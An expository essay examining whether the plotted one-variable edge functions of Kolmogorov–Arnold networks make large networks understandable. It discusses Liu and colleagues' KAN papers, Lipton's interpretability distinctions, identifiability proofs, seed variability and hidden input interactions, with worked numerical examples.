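# Do readable component functions make a large Kolmogorov–Arnold network understandable?

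## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the claim that they can be read

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is an artificial neural network whose connections carry learned functions of one variable and whose nodes only add their inputs. Ziming Liu, a physicist at MIT, and seven colleagues introduced the design in 2024 as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network, which has a single number on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function at each node. Because each function in a KAN has only one variable, anyone can draw it as a curve. When the network has three connections, the curves explain it completely. Many networks in practical use have millions of connections, and it is much less clear that looking at every curve in a KAN of that size would enable a person to understand what it does.

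### How a KAN computes

Take one layer, with the values x₁ to xₙ coming in. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, define it, node j of the next layer has the value

hⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ) = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

where φⱼᵢ is the function on the connection from node i to node j. Such a function is an edge function, and a node between input and output is a hidden node. A layer with n nodes coming in and m going out has n × m edge functions. To make a deeper network one stacks layers, so that the sums from one layer become the inputs of the next. Liu and colleagues write the shape of a network as a list of node counts: a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and therefore 10 + 5 = 15 edge functions.

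Each edge function has two ingredients:

φ(x) = u·b(x) + v·s(x)

The base curve b(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is fixed and normally the same everywhere in the network. The function s(x) is a spline, a smooth curve pieced together from polynomials, and u and v are learned scaling factors. Training shapes the spline by adjusting the heights of overlapping bumps. Each bump covers only a short stretch of the axis, so adjusting it changes only that part of the curve. The number of intervals on the axis is the grid size. A cubic spline with a grid size of 3 has six adjustable bumps, while one with a grid size of 1,000, the finest that Liu and colleagues tried, has 1,003 and can take a far more irregular shape.

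The corresponding layer of an MLP computes

hⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + cⱼ)

with learned numbers w and c and a fixed nonlinear function σ. What differs is the order of operations. An MLP scales its inputs, adds them up and then bends the total, so the contribution of any single connection is a straight line and all the curvature arises after the inputs have mixed. A KAN bends each input separately and adds afterwards. Its curvature therefore belongs to individual connections, where one can plot it. The difference in expressive power is smaller than the difference in appearance: in the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, call it a reasonable criticism that one can rewrite a KAN as an MLP, or an MLP as a KAN.

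Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN to divide one positive number by another, then removed the parts that contributed little. The three remaining edge functions were a logarithm on x, a negative logarithm on y, and an exponential on the connection from the one surviving hidden node to the output. For x = 6 and y = 2, the edge functions on the inputs give 1.792 and −0.693, the hidden node adds these to get 1.099, and the exponential of 1.099 is 3. A reader who knows that log x − log y = log(x/y) can see why the network works for every pair of positive inputs.

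Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. The theorem only inspired KANs, because it concerns two-layer networks whose functions may be too jagged to learn, and Liu and colleagues knew of no version that covers the deeper networks they built.

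### What Liu and colleagues claimed

The 2024 paper supports its claim of readability with a procedure carried out by a hypothetical user, Alice. She has data from a formula she does not know, exp(sin(πx) + y²). She starts with a [2, 5, 1] network and trains it under a penalty that favours few active edge functions. Four of the five hidden nodes turn out to be useless, so she prunes the network, removing connections or nodes that contribute little. Three curves remain, and they look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. She has the software replace each curve with the exact function, trains the few remaining constants until the error drops to machine precision, and prints the resulting formula, which is correct.

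So Alice reads the network after shrinking it from fifteen curves to three. Liu and colleagues openly describe pruned KANs as much more interpretable than unpruned ones. In an appendix on how to get a readable diagram for this same formula, they give three as the ideal number of active edge functions. The abstract of the conference version claims that the edge functions are interpretable and, in a part that is easy to forget, that the "connection graph is also simple enough to be explained".

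Liu put the same idea more loosely in a blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, saying that MLPs combine simple atoms in complicated ways, while KANs combine complicated atoms in simple ways. But the architecture alone does not make the combination simple. A newly built KAN connects every node to every node in the next layer, as an MLP does, and Liu writes that "by sparsification and pruning, we hope" to end up with a simple graph.

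The evidence beyond toy formulas came from mathematics and physics. In knot theory, small KANs recovered relations that mathematicians already knew. In physics, the task was to find a material's mobility edge, the boundary between states in which an electron spreads out and states in which it stays in one place. For one of the three models that Liu and colleagues studied, the theoretical boundary is E + exp(p) − λ cosh p = 0. A [4, 3, 1, 1] KAN, with sixteen edge functions, classified the states with 98.4% accuracy. The formula that the software extracted automatically was 97.1% accurate but looked nothing like the true one, with nested sines, arctangents and an exponential. A user, Alice, got a much simpler formula, at nearly the same accuracy, by pruning the network to eleven edge functions and guessing that it should include a hyperbolic cosine. This was a real success for a person working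 with a plot, but she supplied the decisive idea, and sixteen curves were already enough to produce an expression that is hard to understand.

Liu and colleagues present KANs as a tool for interactive use. They report that KANs came second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for recovering formulas from data, but argue that such benchmarks do not measure the value of letting a user watch the training and intervene. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up paper, extended the work from finding formulas to finding which inputs matter and which parts of a network form modules. Its test problems were again scientific and included conserved quantities, symmetries and laws for how materials respond to stress.

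In the conference version, Liu and colleagues also trained much larger KANs to reproduce images and compared them with other networks on accuracy and training time. Each of these KANs had four hidden layers of 128 nodes, giving it 49,536 edge functions. Liu and colleagues also suggested that KANs could replace the MLPs inside transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they named the small scale of their examples as the major limitation of the work.

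Users soon began asking whether KANs would be the basis of the next large language models. Liu answered in an author's note in pykan's *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, the page that introduces the accompanying software. Liu reported designing KANs with small examples from mathematics and physics in mind and having no good intuition about language models, and added that "interpretability can mean wildly different things for LLM and for science". In the page's practical advice, Liu also starts small, using a [5, 1, 1] network with six edge functions for a task with five inputs and one output, and widening it only if that fails.

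Liu did not explain the difference, but Rowan and Doostan (2025) help to do so in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. They found that researchers who extract equations from data use "interpretable" in three senses. An equation may be sparse, meaning short and made of familiar functions; it may be transparent, meaning a reader can easily tell how it behaves over a wide range of inputs; or the reader may know the mechanism, the physical meaning of its terms. All sixteen of the earlier works they compared relied on sparsity and only two on mechanism, which Rowan and Doostan think is a mistake. In their example, a fit to data gives the displacement of a beam under a force F as u = λ₁F − λ₂F², with both constants positive. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening at large deflections, and also sees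 that the formula must fail at high forces, where it predicts that the beam bends less as the load grows. If F is instead hours of study and u a test score, the equation is just as short, but it is no longer obvious what the two terms represent or where the formula stops making sense.

Something similar happened with a KAN in the 2024 paper that was trained on the relativistic formula for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues expected the network to need five layers, but after pruning, two were enough. They later saw that this works because one can apply the inverse hyperbolic tangent to each velocity, add the results and apply the hyperbolic tangent to the sum. Physicists call the transformed velocity rapidity. A reader who knows about rapidity will recognise the network as textbook physics, but other readers will see a few smooth curves and no particular reason for them.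 Liu and colleagues remark that such compact solutions may make interpretability "subtle".

People mostly want to know what a language model will do and how to change it. They don't expect to discover a law of nature by studying it, so they have to judge a list of readable parts by whether it helps them predict and change what the model does.

### Readable parts and an understandable whole

Eight years before KANs appeared, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model transparent. A model has decomposability if each of its parts (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. It has simulatability if a person can contemplate the entire model at once, which Lipton takes to mean working through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the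 Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this distinction. It counts a model's "shape functions", which are closely related to edge functions, among the components that a person should be able to analyse independently.

KANs seem to be a clear case of decomposability, at least in the first layer, where the horizontal axis of every plot is a named input such as a force or an angle. The case is weaker in later layers, where the input to an edge function is the unnamed sum at a hidden node, because decomposability, as Lipton points out, also requires interpretable inputs. Lipton also warns against trusting intuitive parts too quickly. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination is easy to read, but it can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who looks at it alone can draw the wrong conclusion.

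Simulatability depends on a model's size. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise says that a person cannot work out a decision in their head from a very large number of rules, however simple each rule is. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a decomposable model becomes simulatable only when it is self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole.

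A large KAN does badly here, and Lipton's discussion of trees helps explain why. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes, but a person can trace a single prediction because it follows one short path from root to leaf. In an unpruned KAN, every prediction uses every edge function. The image network has 49,536 of them, so someone who read one value off one curve each second would need almost fourteen hours to work out the brightness of a single pixel. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is a matter of opinion, but it is hard to imagine anyone considering fourteen hours reasonable.

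The disputed inference is that because every part of the network is readable (decomposability), the whole is understood (simulatability, or something close to it). Liu and colleagues did not draw this inference for large networks, since they limited their claim to simple graphs. It becomes tempting when someone uses the architecture without that limit, as would happen if KANs replaced the MLPs in a language model. The inference still has some merit. Nobody understands an airliner or a tax code by replaying it step by step, and someone who wanted to write a reliable summary of a network would surely rather start from readable parts than unreadable ones. Whether such a summary exists for a given network, and whether the curves help anyone find it, are empirical questions.

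Part of the difficulty may lie in what the hidden nodes represent. The terms for describing this come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping patterns of activity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that some activity represents a concept only if raising or lowering the activity changes the behaviour associated with that concept. A curve that leads out of a polysemantic hidden node can be smooth and easy to describe even though the quantity on its horizontal axis has no single meaning.

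### Four tests of understanding

We need a definition of "understood" that someone could check. Barez and colleagues describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. From this we can derive four things that someone who understands a network should be able to do. The three-curve division network is a useful benchmark because someone reading its plots can do all four.

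The reader should be able to predict what the network does on new inputs. This is trivial for the division network, which will give 2.5 for 10 and 4. The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this ability, called simulatability, by having respondents choose a formula's output from several options. It separately measured decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. A person could do well on the decomposability questions and badly on the simulatability ones, which would be the worry with a large KAN.

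The reader should also be able to find the cause of an output. If a faulty copy of the network returned 4 for the inputs 6 and 2, the reader would have three values to check, and one would be wrong. In larger networks, the reader may stop searching too early. Barez and colleagues note that analysts can find one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others, so it is hard to tell whether the one they found would be sufficient.

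Someone who understands a network should also be able to edit it with the expected effect. For example, flipping the sign of the curve on y makes the network add the logarithms, so it multiplies its inputs, and 6 and 2 now give 12. But Barez and colleagues write that even when researchers have found a mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, they may not be able to control the behaviour reliably, and a change that works in one setting may fail in another.

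The hardest test is to rule out unwanted behaviour, because it concerns every input, including those nobody has tried. An explanation that misses one pathway might still give good predictions on ordinary inputs and support a useful edit, yet be worthless as a guarantee. It is easy to prove that the division network's output can never be negative, because its last function is an exponential and exponentials are always positive. But this proof holds only once Alice has replaced the learned curve with the exact function. The learned spline was fitted over a bounded range, so even if its plot looks like an exponential, it doesn't guarantee positive values outside that range.

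## What one plotted edge function tells a reader

In the three-curve division network, the plot for the connection from x is a logarithm. A reader can find 6 on the horizontal axis and read off 1.792, the amount that x = 6 adds to the hidden node whatever the value of y. The plot shows part of the computation itself, whereas importance scores for other networks are estimates made afterwards by probing.

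A reader can trust the shape of a curve only where the training data constrained it. Where almost no training examples fall, the spline's bumps can take nearly any height without affecting the training error. Wei Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, had this problem with curves that lead out of hidden nodes. Without a cap on the heights, their fitting procedure would have set some as high as 7,680, where the cap was below 10. They warn that an uncapped fit can match or beat a capped one on the training data and still be far worse on new inputs. A curve alone doesn't show where the data were thin, so it helps to mark the training examples along the axis.

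The diagrams that Ziming Liu and colleagues draw also show size, because their software fades out curves whose average magnitude is small. This helps when there are many inputs. They trained a [17, 1, 14] KAN to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps mathematicians tell knots apart, from seventeen other properties. Three properties stood out in the diagram, and a new network using only those three was 78.2% accurate, compared with 81.6% using all seventeen. DeepMind's earlier analysis of an MLP on the same data had found the imaginary part of one geometric quantity most important, but in the KAN diagram the real part was the most visible. The diagram only suggested that the real part was more important, so Liu and colleagues tested how well each part predicts the signature alone. Accuracy was 65.0% with the real part and 43.8% with the imaginary part.

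Some curves are hard to put into words. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, point out that functions of one variable can be very complex, with many pieces that rise and fall. But one of the KANs that Ziming Liu and colleagues trained contained a rapidly oscillating Bessel function, and a reader who has never heard of Bessel functions can still see where it peaks. Even when the curve is simple and the data are plentiful, the reader has to know what the horizontal axis measures.

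### What is on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis of a plotted edge function is a named input only in the first layer. In later layers, it is the sum at a hidden node. In Alice's network for exp(sin(πx) + y²), the last curve is an exponential, and its horizontal axis is sin(πx) + y². A value of 1 on this axis can come from x = 0.5 and y = 0, from x = 0 and y = 1, or from infinitely many other pairs, and the exponential maps all of them to about 2.718. The plot shows this output, but the reader needs the first two curves to learn which inputs produce a 1.

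Sometimes the sum at a node is a quantity the reader can name. Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on the formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two points in a plane, and pruning left the structure they expected. One hidden node held the horizontal separation of the points, another held the vertical separation, and a node in the next layer held the squared distance, so anyone who remembers school geometry can label every axis in that network.

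This gets much harder as the layers widen. In the image network with 128 nodes per hidden layer, the axis of a second-layer curve combines one curve in the pixel's horizontal position with one in its vertical position, which a reader could draw as a map of the image. In the third layer, each axis is a sum of 128 second-layer curves, which depend on 256 first-layer curves. A third-layer plot still gives the exact output for an axis value of 0.4, but finding which pixels have that value requires reading 384 other plots.

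### A single layer

A KAN with no hidden layer avoids the problem. Its output is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

which statisticians call an additive model. Every axis has a name, and a prediction is just the sum of the heights on n plots. The curves are also almost unique. One can raise a curve by 5 and lower another by 5 without changing any prediction, but this freedom disappears if one centres every curve, so that its average is zero, and keeps a single constant on the side. After that, the function leaves no choice: hold all inputs but one fixed, move that one, and the change in the output traces out its curve.

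This argument requires inputs that can vary independently, and in real data they often can't. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the target is their sum. The curves x₁ and x₂ fit perfectly, but so do 5x₁ and −3x₂. A reader who saw the second pair would conclude that raising x₂ lowers the target. The vaccination weight in Lipton's model of flu risk can mislead for the same reason. If the inputs are imperfectly correlated, the data favour one answer, though perhaps weakly. Liu, Chatzi and Lai exclude the problem by assuming that every region of the input space has a positive probability of producing data.

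Ziming Liu and colleagues also trained [18, 1, 1] KANs to tell real knots from shuffled data. They fixed the last curve as a bell shape centred on zero, so that for real knots the eighteen input curves had to add up to roughly zero. Apart from that bell, the model is additive. Some of the networks captured the dependence of the signature on two geometric quantities, but their diagrams also showed visible curves for two further properties. These two are closely related to each other, and Liu and colleagues concluded that both could be left out. A reader who treated every visible curve as a sign of a relevant property would have counted five instead of three.

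### Whether other curves would do as well

With a hidden layer, the question of uniqueness becomes more serious. Components of a model are identifiable if the function that the whole network computes fixes them uniquely. If they are not, a reader may be interpreting a shape that a different and equally accurate network would not have. Liu, Chatzi and Lai study this for KANs with one hidden layer, which they write as

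f(x) = g₁(T₁) + … + g_Q(T_Q), where T_q = ψ_q1(x₁) + … + ψ_qd(x_d)

Here d is the number of inputs and Q is the number of hidden nodes. The inner curves ψ lead into the hidden nodes, and the outer curves g lead out of them. The paper's Proposition 2 lists ways to change the curves without changing f.

The mildest change is a shift, which adds constants to the inner curves and moves the outer curve sideways by their total, leaving the output the same. Centring removes this freedom, but the hidden nodes can still be reordered, and Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that a change of scale also remains possible. This means multiplying all of a node's inner curves by any nonzero number a and replacing the outer curve g(u) with g(u/a). With a = 2, the division network has the curves 2 log x, −2 log y and exp(u/2). For x = 6 and y = 2, the hidden node is 2.197 instead of 1.099, and the output is still 3.

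If a hidden node has only one input, many more pairs of inner and outer curves give the same output. For example, a network can compute x³ by cubing in either curve and having the other pass its input on unchanged. In general, one can apply any continuous function that always rises or always falls to the inner curve's output, and undo it in the outer curve. A reader can therefore learn very little from the shape of the inner plot except where it turns.

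With two or more hidden nodes, curves can also mix. If there are two nodes and both outer curves are the identity, which passes the hidden value on unchanged, only the sum of the two inner curves on each input matters. Apart from constants, a contribution of x² could appear as ½x² on both nodes, or as x² + sin(20x) on one and −sin(20x) on the other. A reader who saw only the first of those last two curves might look for the cause of an oscillation that the whole network doesn't have. Exact cancellation needs straight outer curves, but curves that are nearly straight over the range in use still allow approximate cancellation.

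Proposition 3, the positive result, concerns a single hidden node with at least two active inputs, meaning inputs whose curves are not constant. All the curves must be continuous, and the outer curve must be strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls. Under these conditions, any two sets of curves that compute the same function differ only by a shift and a scale. Centring the inner curves and scaling them so that their mean squares add up to 1 makes them unique except for a common sign.

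The proof explains why a second input makes such a difference. Suppose that two networks, with inner curves ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ̃₁, ψ̃₂, give the same outputs. Because a monotone outer curve can be undone, the hidden value in the second network must be some function h of the hidden value in the first:

h(ψ₁(x) + ψ₂(y)) = ψ̃₁(x) + ψ̃₂(y)

So h must turn one sum into another. This is Pexider's equation, and its only continuous solutions are straight lines. Each new curve is therefore the old one multiplied by a common factor, plus a constant. With a single input there is no sum to preserve, so any monotone h works.

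The division network meets the conditions, at least over a range of inputs that stays away from zero. Any KAN that divides exactly with one hidden node must therefore contain the same logarithms, up to shift and scale, however it was trained. Any network with one hidden node that computes the relativistic velocity formula must likewise contain the rapidity curves, up to shift and scale. However, Proposition 3 does not cover the pruned network that Ziming Liu and colleagues list for this formula, because its shape is [2, 2, 1], with two hidden nodes.

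Uniqueness with two or more hidden nodes is an open question. Liu, Chatzi and Lai say that a proof would have to rule out cases in which the hidden values are linearly related. It would also have to deal with functions such as the product xy, which equals both ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² and ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²). The inner curves in the first version are all straight lines, while one node in the second has parabolas, so no shift or scale turns one version into the other. The proposition also doesn't cover outer curves that rise and then fall, and they leave deeper networks to future work. It therefore covers the networks Alice ends up with after pruning but hardly any of the ones she starts with.

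### A fit that converges while its curves do not

More data improve the fit of the function as a whole, but they don't settle the matter. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that if the target has the form of their KANs and its curves have r derivatives, the expected squared error of the best fit to n examples shrinks at least as fast as (log n / n)^(2r/(2r+1)). For r = 2, and ignoring the logarithm, ten times as much data cuts the error about sixfold. This rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

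The individual curves may nevertheless never settle down, because the scale factor a can be −1. Take the function (x² + y)³. A KAN can compute it with either of these sets of curves:

| | Curve on x | Curve on y | Hidden node at x = 1, y = 2 | Outer curve | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x² | y | 3 | u³ | 27 |
| Flipped | −x² | −y | −3 | −u³ | 27 |

The two networks agree for every x and y, so no amount of data favours one over the other. As the number of examples grows from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, the best fit might switch from the original curves to the flipped ones and back again. The error would go to zero while the curve on y kept switching between rising and falling. Liu, Chatzi and Lai use the flip for their counterexample because, unlike very large scale factors, it stays within the limits that their fitting procedure puts on the size and steepness of the curves.

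The flip also works for the specific edge functions used by Ziming Liu and colleagues, which combine a fixed base curve, b(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), with a spline. Since b(−u) = b(u) − u, and a cubic spline can represent the straight line −u exactly, the mirrored outer curve is again a base curve plus a spline. Their software could therefore produce either version on a grid that is symmetric around zero.

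A rising curve in the first layer therefore doesn't imply that the output rises with the input. In both versions of the example, raising y raises the output, though the curve on y rises in one and falls in the other. To find the direction, a reader has to multiply the inner curve's slope by the outer curve's slope at the current hidden value. At x = 1 and y = 2, this gives 1 × 27 in the original network and (−1) × (−27) in the flipped one.

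Comparing the curves that enter the same node is safer. At this point the curve on x has slope 2 and the curve on y has slope 1. After the flip the slopes are −2 and −1, and their ratio is still 2. With one hidden node, this ratio equals the ratio of the output's sensitivities to x and y, because the outer slope cancels. A small increase in x therefore changes the output about twice as much as an equal increase in y, whichever set of curves training found.

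### The same freedom in multilayer perceptrons

MLPs have similar ambiguities. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) recounts Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 observation that reordering the nodes within a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. In *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues (2026) proved that KANs have the same symmetry, whatever formula is used for the edge functions. Five hidden nodes can be ordered in 120 ways. Reordering moves the curves without changing their shapes, so it isn't a problem for someone reading one network. It does make two networks harder to compare, because the third node in one may correspond to the fifth in the other.

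An MLP's fixed function determines whether a node's sign or scale can change without changing the network's output. With the hyperbolic tangent, one can flip the sign of every weight into and out of a node, including its constant term, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). But the outgoing weights can't compensate for doubling the incoming ones, because tanh(2u) is not a multiple of tanh(u). With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, one can double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones, but flipping the signs changes the output. A KAN always allows both changes, because its outer curves are learned and can absorb them.

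A KAN thus has at least as much freedom of this kind as an MLP. When Schoots and colleagues rewrite an MLP as a KAN, each edge function after the first layer is the old fixed function times a weight, plus in some cases a constant. In that form one can stretch or mirror the outer curves freely, and the result usually no longer corresponds to an MLP with the original fixed function. A large network has many more such alternatives. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) reconstructs all 884,736 edge functions in the feed-forward layers of a language model, and a vast number of other sets of functions would compute exactly the same output.

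Ziming Liu and colleagues made a different comparison, which favours KANs. They built a hybrid with learned curves on the nodes and ordinary weights on the connections, and found it much less readable than a KAN on the same simple formulas. They tentatively suggested that the weights leave too much freedom, so the curves are hardly constrained. This is plausible, because in the hybrid either the weights or the curves can absorb a change of scale, and each hidden value mixes the others through a table of numbers. A KAN has no such table, but the curves after a hidden node can still undo a change of scale or sign in the curves before it.

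### Normalisation and sparsity

Much of this freedom is easy to remove without retraining the network. Shift, scale and sign are conventions, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. One can centre the inner curves, rescale them to a standard size and, if the outer curve is monotone, choose the sign that makes it rise. For a single hidden node with at least two active inputs, the plots are then unique by Proposition 3, and a rising inner curve means a rising output.

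Shift and scale hardly matter for recognising a formula. The software by Ziming Liu and colleagues takes a candidate function f, such as a sine or a logarithm, and fits the four constants in c·f(ax + b) + d to the learned curve. It can therefore recognise a logarithm at any height, scale or sign.

Mixing between hidden nodes is harder to undo afterwards, but a penalty during training can discourage it. Liu and colleagues penalise the total magnitude of the edge functions, where the magnitude of one function is the average of |φ(x)| over the training data. This makes cancelling wiggles expensive, since sin(20x) on one node and −sin(20x) on another both add to the total. It does nothing about duplicates, however: ½x² on two nodes has the same total magnitude as x² on one. So they add an entropy penalty for each layer,

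S = −Σ p log p

where p is each edge function's share of the layer's total magnitude. If one curve has the whole share, S is zero, and if two curves have half each, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Liu and colleagues report that on the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²), training without the entropy penalty left many duplicate functions.

The penalties don't affect a curve's sign, because a curve and its mirror image have the same magnitude, but they do affect its scale. Halving all of a node's inner curves and compressing its outer curve horizontally to match lowers the total magnitude without changing the output, so the height of an inner curve partly reflects the penalty and the limits of the spline grid. In the faded diagrams, it therefore makes sense to compare how faint two curves are when they enter the same node, as in the seventeen-input knot network. If they enter different nodes, the fainter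 one may just feed a steeper outer curve.

### How much the curves vary between training runs

The proofs establish what could vary when people train the same network twice, but experiments are needed to show how much does. The knot data give the most encouraging answer. Ziming Liu and colleagues trained 200 of their eighteen-input networks, using 100 random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a network's initial state) at each of two penalty strengths. All 200 fell into three groups, each matching a known relation. One was V = μλ, where V is the knot's cusp volume and μ and λ are two lengths. It appeared as three logarithmic curves, with the curve for V opposite in sign to the other two. The last curve is a symmetric bell, so flipping the signs of all the input curves would have made no difference, and only the contrast between V and the other two is meaningful.

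That is far less variety than the symmetries would allow, probably in large part because of sparsity. But a reader with only one of the networks would have seen one relation and might have taken it for the whole structure of the data. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in an artificial dataset with six variables, where one seed revealed a relation among the first three variables and another seed revealed a relation between the fourth and fifth. They also mention that unlucky seeds in their formula experiments produced pruned networks that were larger than necessary.

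Some studies use more seeds, but they measure accuracy rather than the learned curves. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) compares 468 seeds for one KAN with several hundred for an MLP. Some KAN seeds ended in very large validation errors, while the MLP's error varied relatively little. Two runs that differ that much in accuracy can't be computing the same function, so at least some of their curves must differ by more than a change of convention.

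The most direct evidence on reading individual curves comes from *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026). They trained KANs on data from each of ten physics formulas, then used software to replace every learned curve with the best match from a library of 25 functions. The standard method matches each curve in isolation. With this method, the chosen functions and the final formulas often changed after small changes to the seed, the width or the pruning. One reason is that a plot covers only a bounded range, on which several functions may fit almost equally well. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x and x differ by at most 0.021.

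Judging each curve in isolation could lead to very large errors. On one formula, the average test error over three seeds was 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210. Sovrano and colleagues then tried inserting each candidate function into the full network, retraining briefly, and keeping the one that gave the lowest overall error. On the same formula, this reduced the average to 0.735 and the standard deviation to 0.394. In a wider test that varied width, penalty strength and pruning, methods of this kind had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas, so testing a function in the full network was often the most reliable way to identify a curve. On the other three formulas, the best results came from judging curves in isolation after building them from a different kind of bump.

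These figures are also prediction errors, and Sovrano and colleagues leave a measure of agreement between the recovered formulas to future work. To compare curves directly, researchers would have to match the hidden nodes of two networks, centre and rescale their curves, choose a common sign, and then measure the distance between the plots. None of these studies reports that distance, so how much the curves of a large KAN would change after retraining remains unknown.

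## How interactions between inputs disappear from the plots

Even if training produced the same curves every time, someone who read them one by one could miss how the inputs work together. Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure, but only in patients who don't take a second drug. The two drugs then interact. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two inputs interact when the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. A KAN can represent an interaction only if it has hidden nodes, because without them it just adds up a separate contribution from each input. Even with hidden nodes, each curve has only one input.

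### Three curves at once

The derivative ∂f/∂x measures how a small change in x affects a smooth function f. If x and y interact, this effect varies with y, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is not zero everywhere. If it is zero everywhere, f is the sum of two functions, one that doesn't involve x and one that doesn't involve y.

For a KAN with one hidden layer, write

f = Σ_q g_q(T_q), where T_q = Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j)

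As before, ψ stands for inner curves, g for outer curves and T for hidden values. Let x and y be two of the inputs. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x = Σ_q g_q′(T_q) · ψ_qx′(x)

On the right-hand side, y appears only inside T_q. Differentiating again, this time with respect to y, therefore gives

∂²f/∂x∂y = Σ_q g_q″(T_q) · ψ_qx′(x) · ψ_qy′(y)

Each hidden node's contribution to the interaction between x and y is the bend of its outer curve at T_q times the slopes of its inner curves for x and y. The contribution is zero if the outer curve is straight at that point or either inner curve is flat. To find it, a reader needs all three plots and the value of T_q, which depends on every input that enters the node. A third input z can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the interaction between x and y.

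The contributions of different nodes can also cancel. Suppose one hidden node computes x + y, another computes x − y, and both have the outer curve ½u². The nodes contribute 1 and −1, so the interaction cancels and the output is x² + y². Turning the second outer curve upside down makes the contributions 1 and 1, and the output becomes 2xy. The two networks share five of their six curves, and in both, x and y meet at nodes with bent outer curves. Friedman and Popescu had the same problem with models built from if-then rules, where several rules involving the same two inputs can almost cancel the interaction between them. They concluded that one has to analyse the full equation, "not just individual components".

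One advantage of the mixed derivative over the curves is that it doesn't depend on which of the many equivalent sets of curves training found. If you double a node's inner curves and stretch its outer curve to match, the inner slopes double and the outer curve's bend falls to a quarter, so the product of the two slopes and the bend stays the same.

### Two ways to multiply 3 by 2

Recall that a KAN can multiply two numbers by adding and subtracting squares:

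xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

A [2, 5, 1] KAN trained on multiplication and then pruned to two hidden nodes ends up with this arrangement. For x = 3 and y = 2, its six curves give the following values:

| | First hidden node | Second hidden node |
|---|---|---|
| Curve on x | x = 3 | x² = 9 |
| Curve on y | y = 2 | y² = 4 |
| Value of the node | 5 | 13 |
| Outer curve | ½u² = 12.5 | −½u = −6.5 |

The output is 12.5 − 6.5 = 6. Three of the curves are straight lines and three are parabolas, so anyone who has taken school algebra can describe each one completely.

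Yet none of the plots shows that the effect of x on the product depends on y. Raising x by 1 adds 2 to the product when y is 2, and adds 5 when y is 5. At x = 3, the line on x has slope 1 and the parabola on x has slope 6 in both cases. To find the effect of x, the reader has to multiply slopes along each path and add the results. When y is 2, the hidden value is 5 and the outer parabola has slope 5 there, so the first path gives 5 × 1, the second gives −½ × 6, and the total is 2. When y is 5, the only change is that the hidden value moves to 8, where the outer parabola has slope 8. The first path then gives 8 × 1, the second still gives −3, and the total is 5.

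In the formula, the first node contributes 1, because its outer curve has a bend of 1 and both inner slopes are 1. The second node has steeper inner curves, with slopes of 6 and 4, but it contributes nothing because its outer curve is straight. The total interaction is 1, so each extra unit of y raises the effect of x by 1.

*KAN 2.0* shows a KAN that learned to multiply using the other identity mentioned earlier, ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², and says that this is "far from obvious" from the diagram. The network had only two hidden nodes, and the researchers who made this judgement had developed the architecture and chosen the task themselves.

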